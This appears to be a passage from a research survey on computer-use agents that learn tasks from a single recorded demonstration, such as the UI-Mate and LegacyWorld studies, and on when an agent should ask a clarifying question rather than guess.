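The proofs also assume that, for every request, each user prefers one answer to all others by at least a minimum margin. The theorem for stored comparisons relies on this assumption and some technical conditions, but doesn't include user diversity as a separate requirement, so it is unclear how much diversity adds in that setting. In Kang's simulation of ten sufficiently different users, the total loss levelled off as predicted. But the simulation ran for 400,000 comparisons, so it doesn't test learning from a few.

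### Teaching an agent to use a computer

As with the robot's path, an agent learning from a recorded workflow has to decide which parts to keep. Suppose a user records themselves claiming a $42 taxi fare by entering the amount, choosing "Travel" and messaging their manager. The next receipt is for a $15 lunch. An agent that replays the recording enters $42 under "Travel" again, while one that infers the goal takes the amount and category from the new receipt. But even this agent can't tell from one recording whether the manager wants a message about every claim or only about larger ones.

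Replaying the demonstrated actions is the older approach. *EchoPath* (2026) traces it to Sikuli, which finds buttons by matching images of the screen, and Ringer, which turns demonstrations on web pages into scripts. Finding a button after it has moved makes replay more reliable, but it doesn't help the agent infer that the amount entered in the demonstration should change.

Newer systems try to generalise. *Work2Skill* (2026) turns a recording into written guidance. It replaces details such as the $42 with descriptions that depend on the task, but keeps the rules, the order of steps and the checks for completion. *ShowUI-Aloha* (2026) uses one human demonstration to guide an agent through variations of a task. *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (2025) uses tutorial videos as demonstrations, so the user doesn't have to record anything, and selects a relevant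 part at each step. The agent can learn how to use a program from such videos, but not how this user's office handles expenses.

*UI-Mate* (2026), from Tencent's Hy Frontier Team, measures the effect of a single demonstration. A vision-language model divides a recording of the demonstration into subtasks, each with a goal and a way to check that it is complete. The agent receives this plan without the original screen coordinates and chooses its actions based on the current screen. To discourage copying, the team also trained the agent with demonstrations that only partly matched the screen or were unrelated to it.

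| Test | Without a demonstration | With one demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 33 office tasks, fully completed | 17.2% | 35.4% |
| The same tasks, average progress | 67.9% | 81.1% |
| 30 tasks from OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, average score | 40.3% | 65.8% |

These are large improvements, but the demonstrations for the office tasks came from a stronger agent that had already completed the same tasks. In the expenses example, that would be like demonstrating the $42 claim and then testing the agent on the same claim, where copying the amount would be correct. The results therefore show that the agent can follow a demonstrated solution, but not whether it can work out which details to change. For 45 of the office tasks, the team also collected human demonstrations of related but different tasks. These would test that ability directly, but the team left the systematic evaluation to future work.

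Part of the improvement may also come from learning how to do the task rather than what the user wants. With instructions alone, GPT-5.6 Sol fully completed 71% of the benchmark's 100 office tasks, while UI-Mate completed 41%. A stronger model could therefore complete many of the tasks without seeing anyone's preferred procedure.

*LegacyWorld* (2026) separates the procedure from the goal more explicitly. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote instructions for each task using one expert recording, the task's parameters and an example of the expected response. A separate specification defined the correct final state, so the recording was needed only for the steps. Some of these, such as keyboard shortcuts and off-screen typing, could be hard to see.

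### Inferring a detail or asking about it

Asking users to describe everything they want is only a partial solution. Shaikh and colleagues' participants could write and revise their own instructions for GPT-4, and many were PhD students with prompting experience. Their instructions still did slightly worse than four examples in the prompt, and much worse than DITTO. *UI-Mate* argues that in office work, spelling out every file name and format can take as much effort as doing the task.

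A user can answer a specific question, such as "Should I message your manager about every claim, or only large ones?", in a few seconds. Demonstrating the rule requires at least one small claim and one large one, and even those wouldn't show the exact threshold. Examples are more useful for a writing style that the user recognises but can't describe.

If the user can answer reliably, a question is worth asking when

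chance of guessing wrong × cost of the mistake > cost of answering

Suppose a user takes 20 seconds to answer a question, and the agent has a 10% chance of guessing wrong if it doesn't ask. If a badly formatted date takes one minute to fix, guessing adds an average of six seconds of work, so the agent should guess. If sending a file to the wrong client causes ten hours of work, guessing adds an average of one hour, so the agent should ask.

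The agent needs a realistic estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Ten recordings of large claims could make it overconfident about small ones, as with the repeated mug demonstrations. It also has to come up with the right question. None of these studies directly compares asking a clarifying question with getting another example to fill in the same missing detail, so they don't show how often current agents would ask at the right moment.

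An agent can also make a wrong guess less harmful by filling in the expense claim, drafting the message to the manager, and letting the user check both before it submits anything. If the message is unnecessary, deleting it prevents the mistake and gives the agent an example of a claim that doesn't need one.
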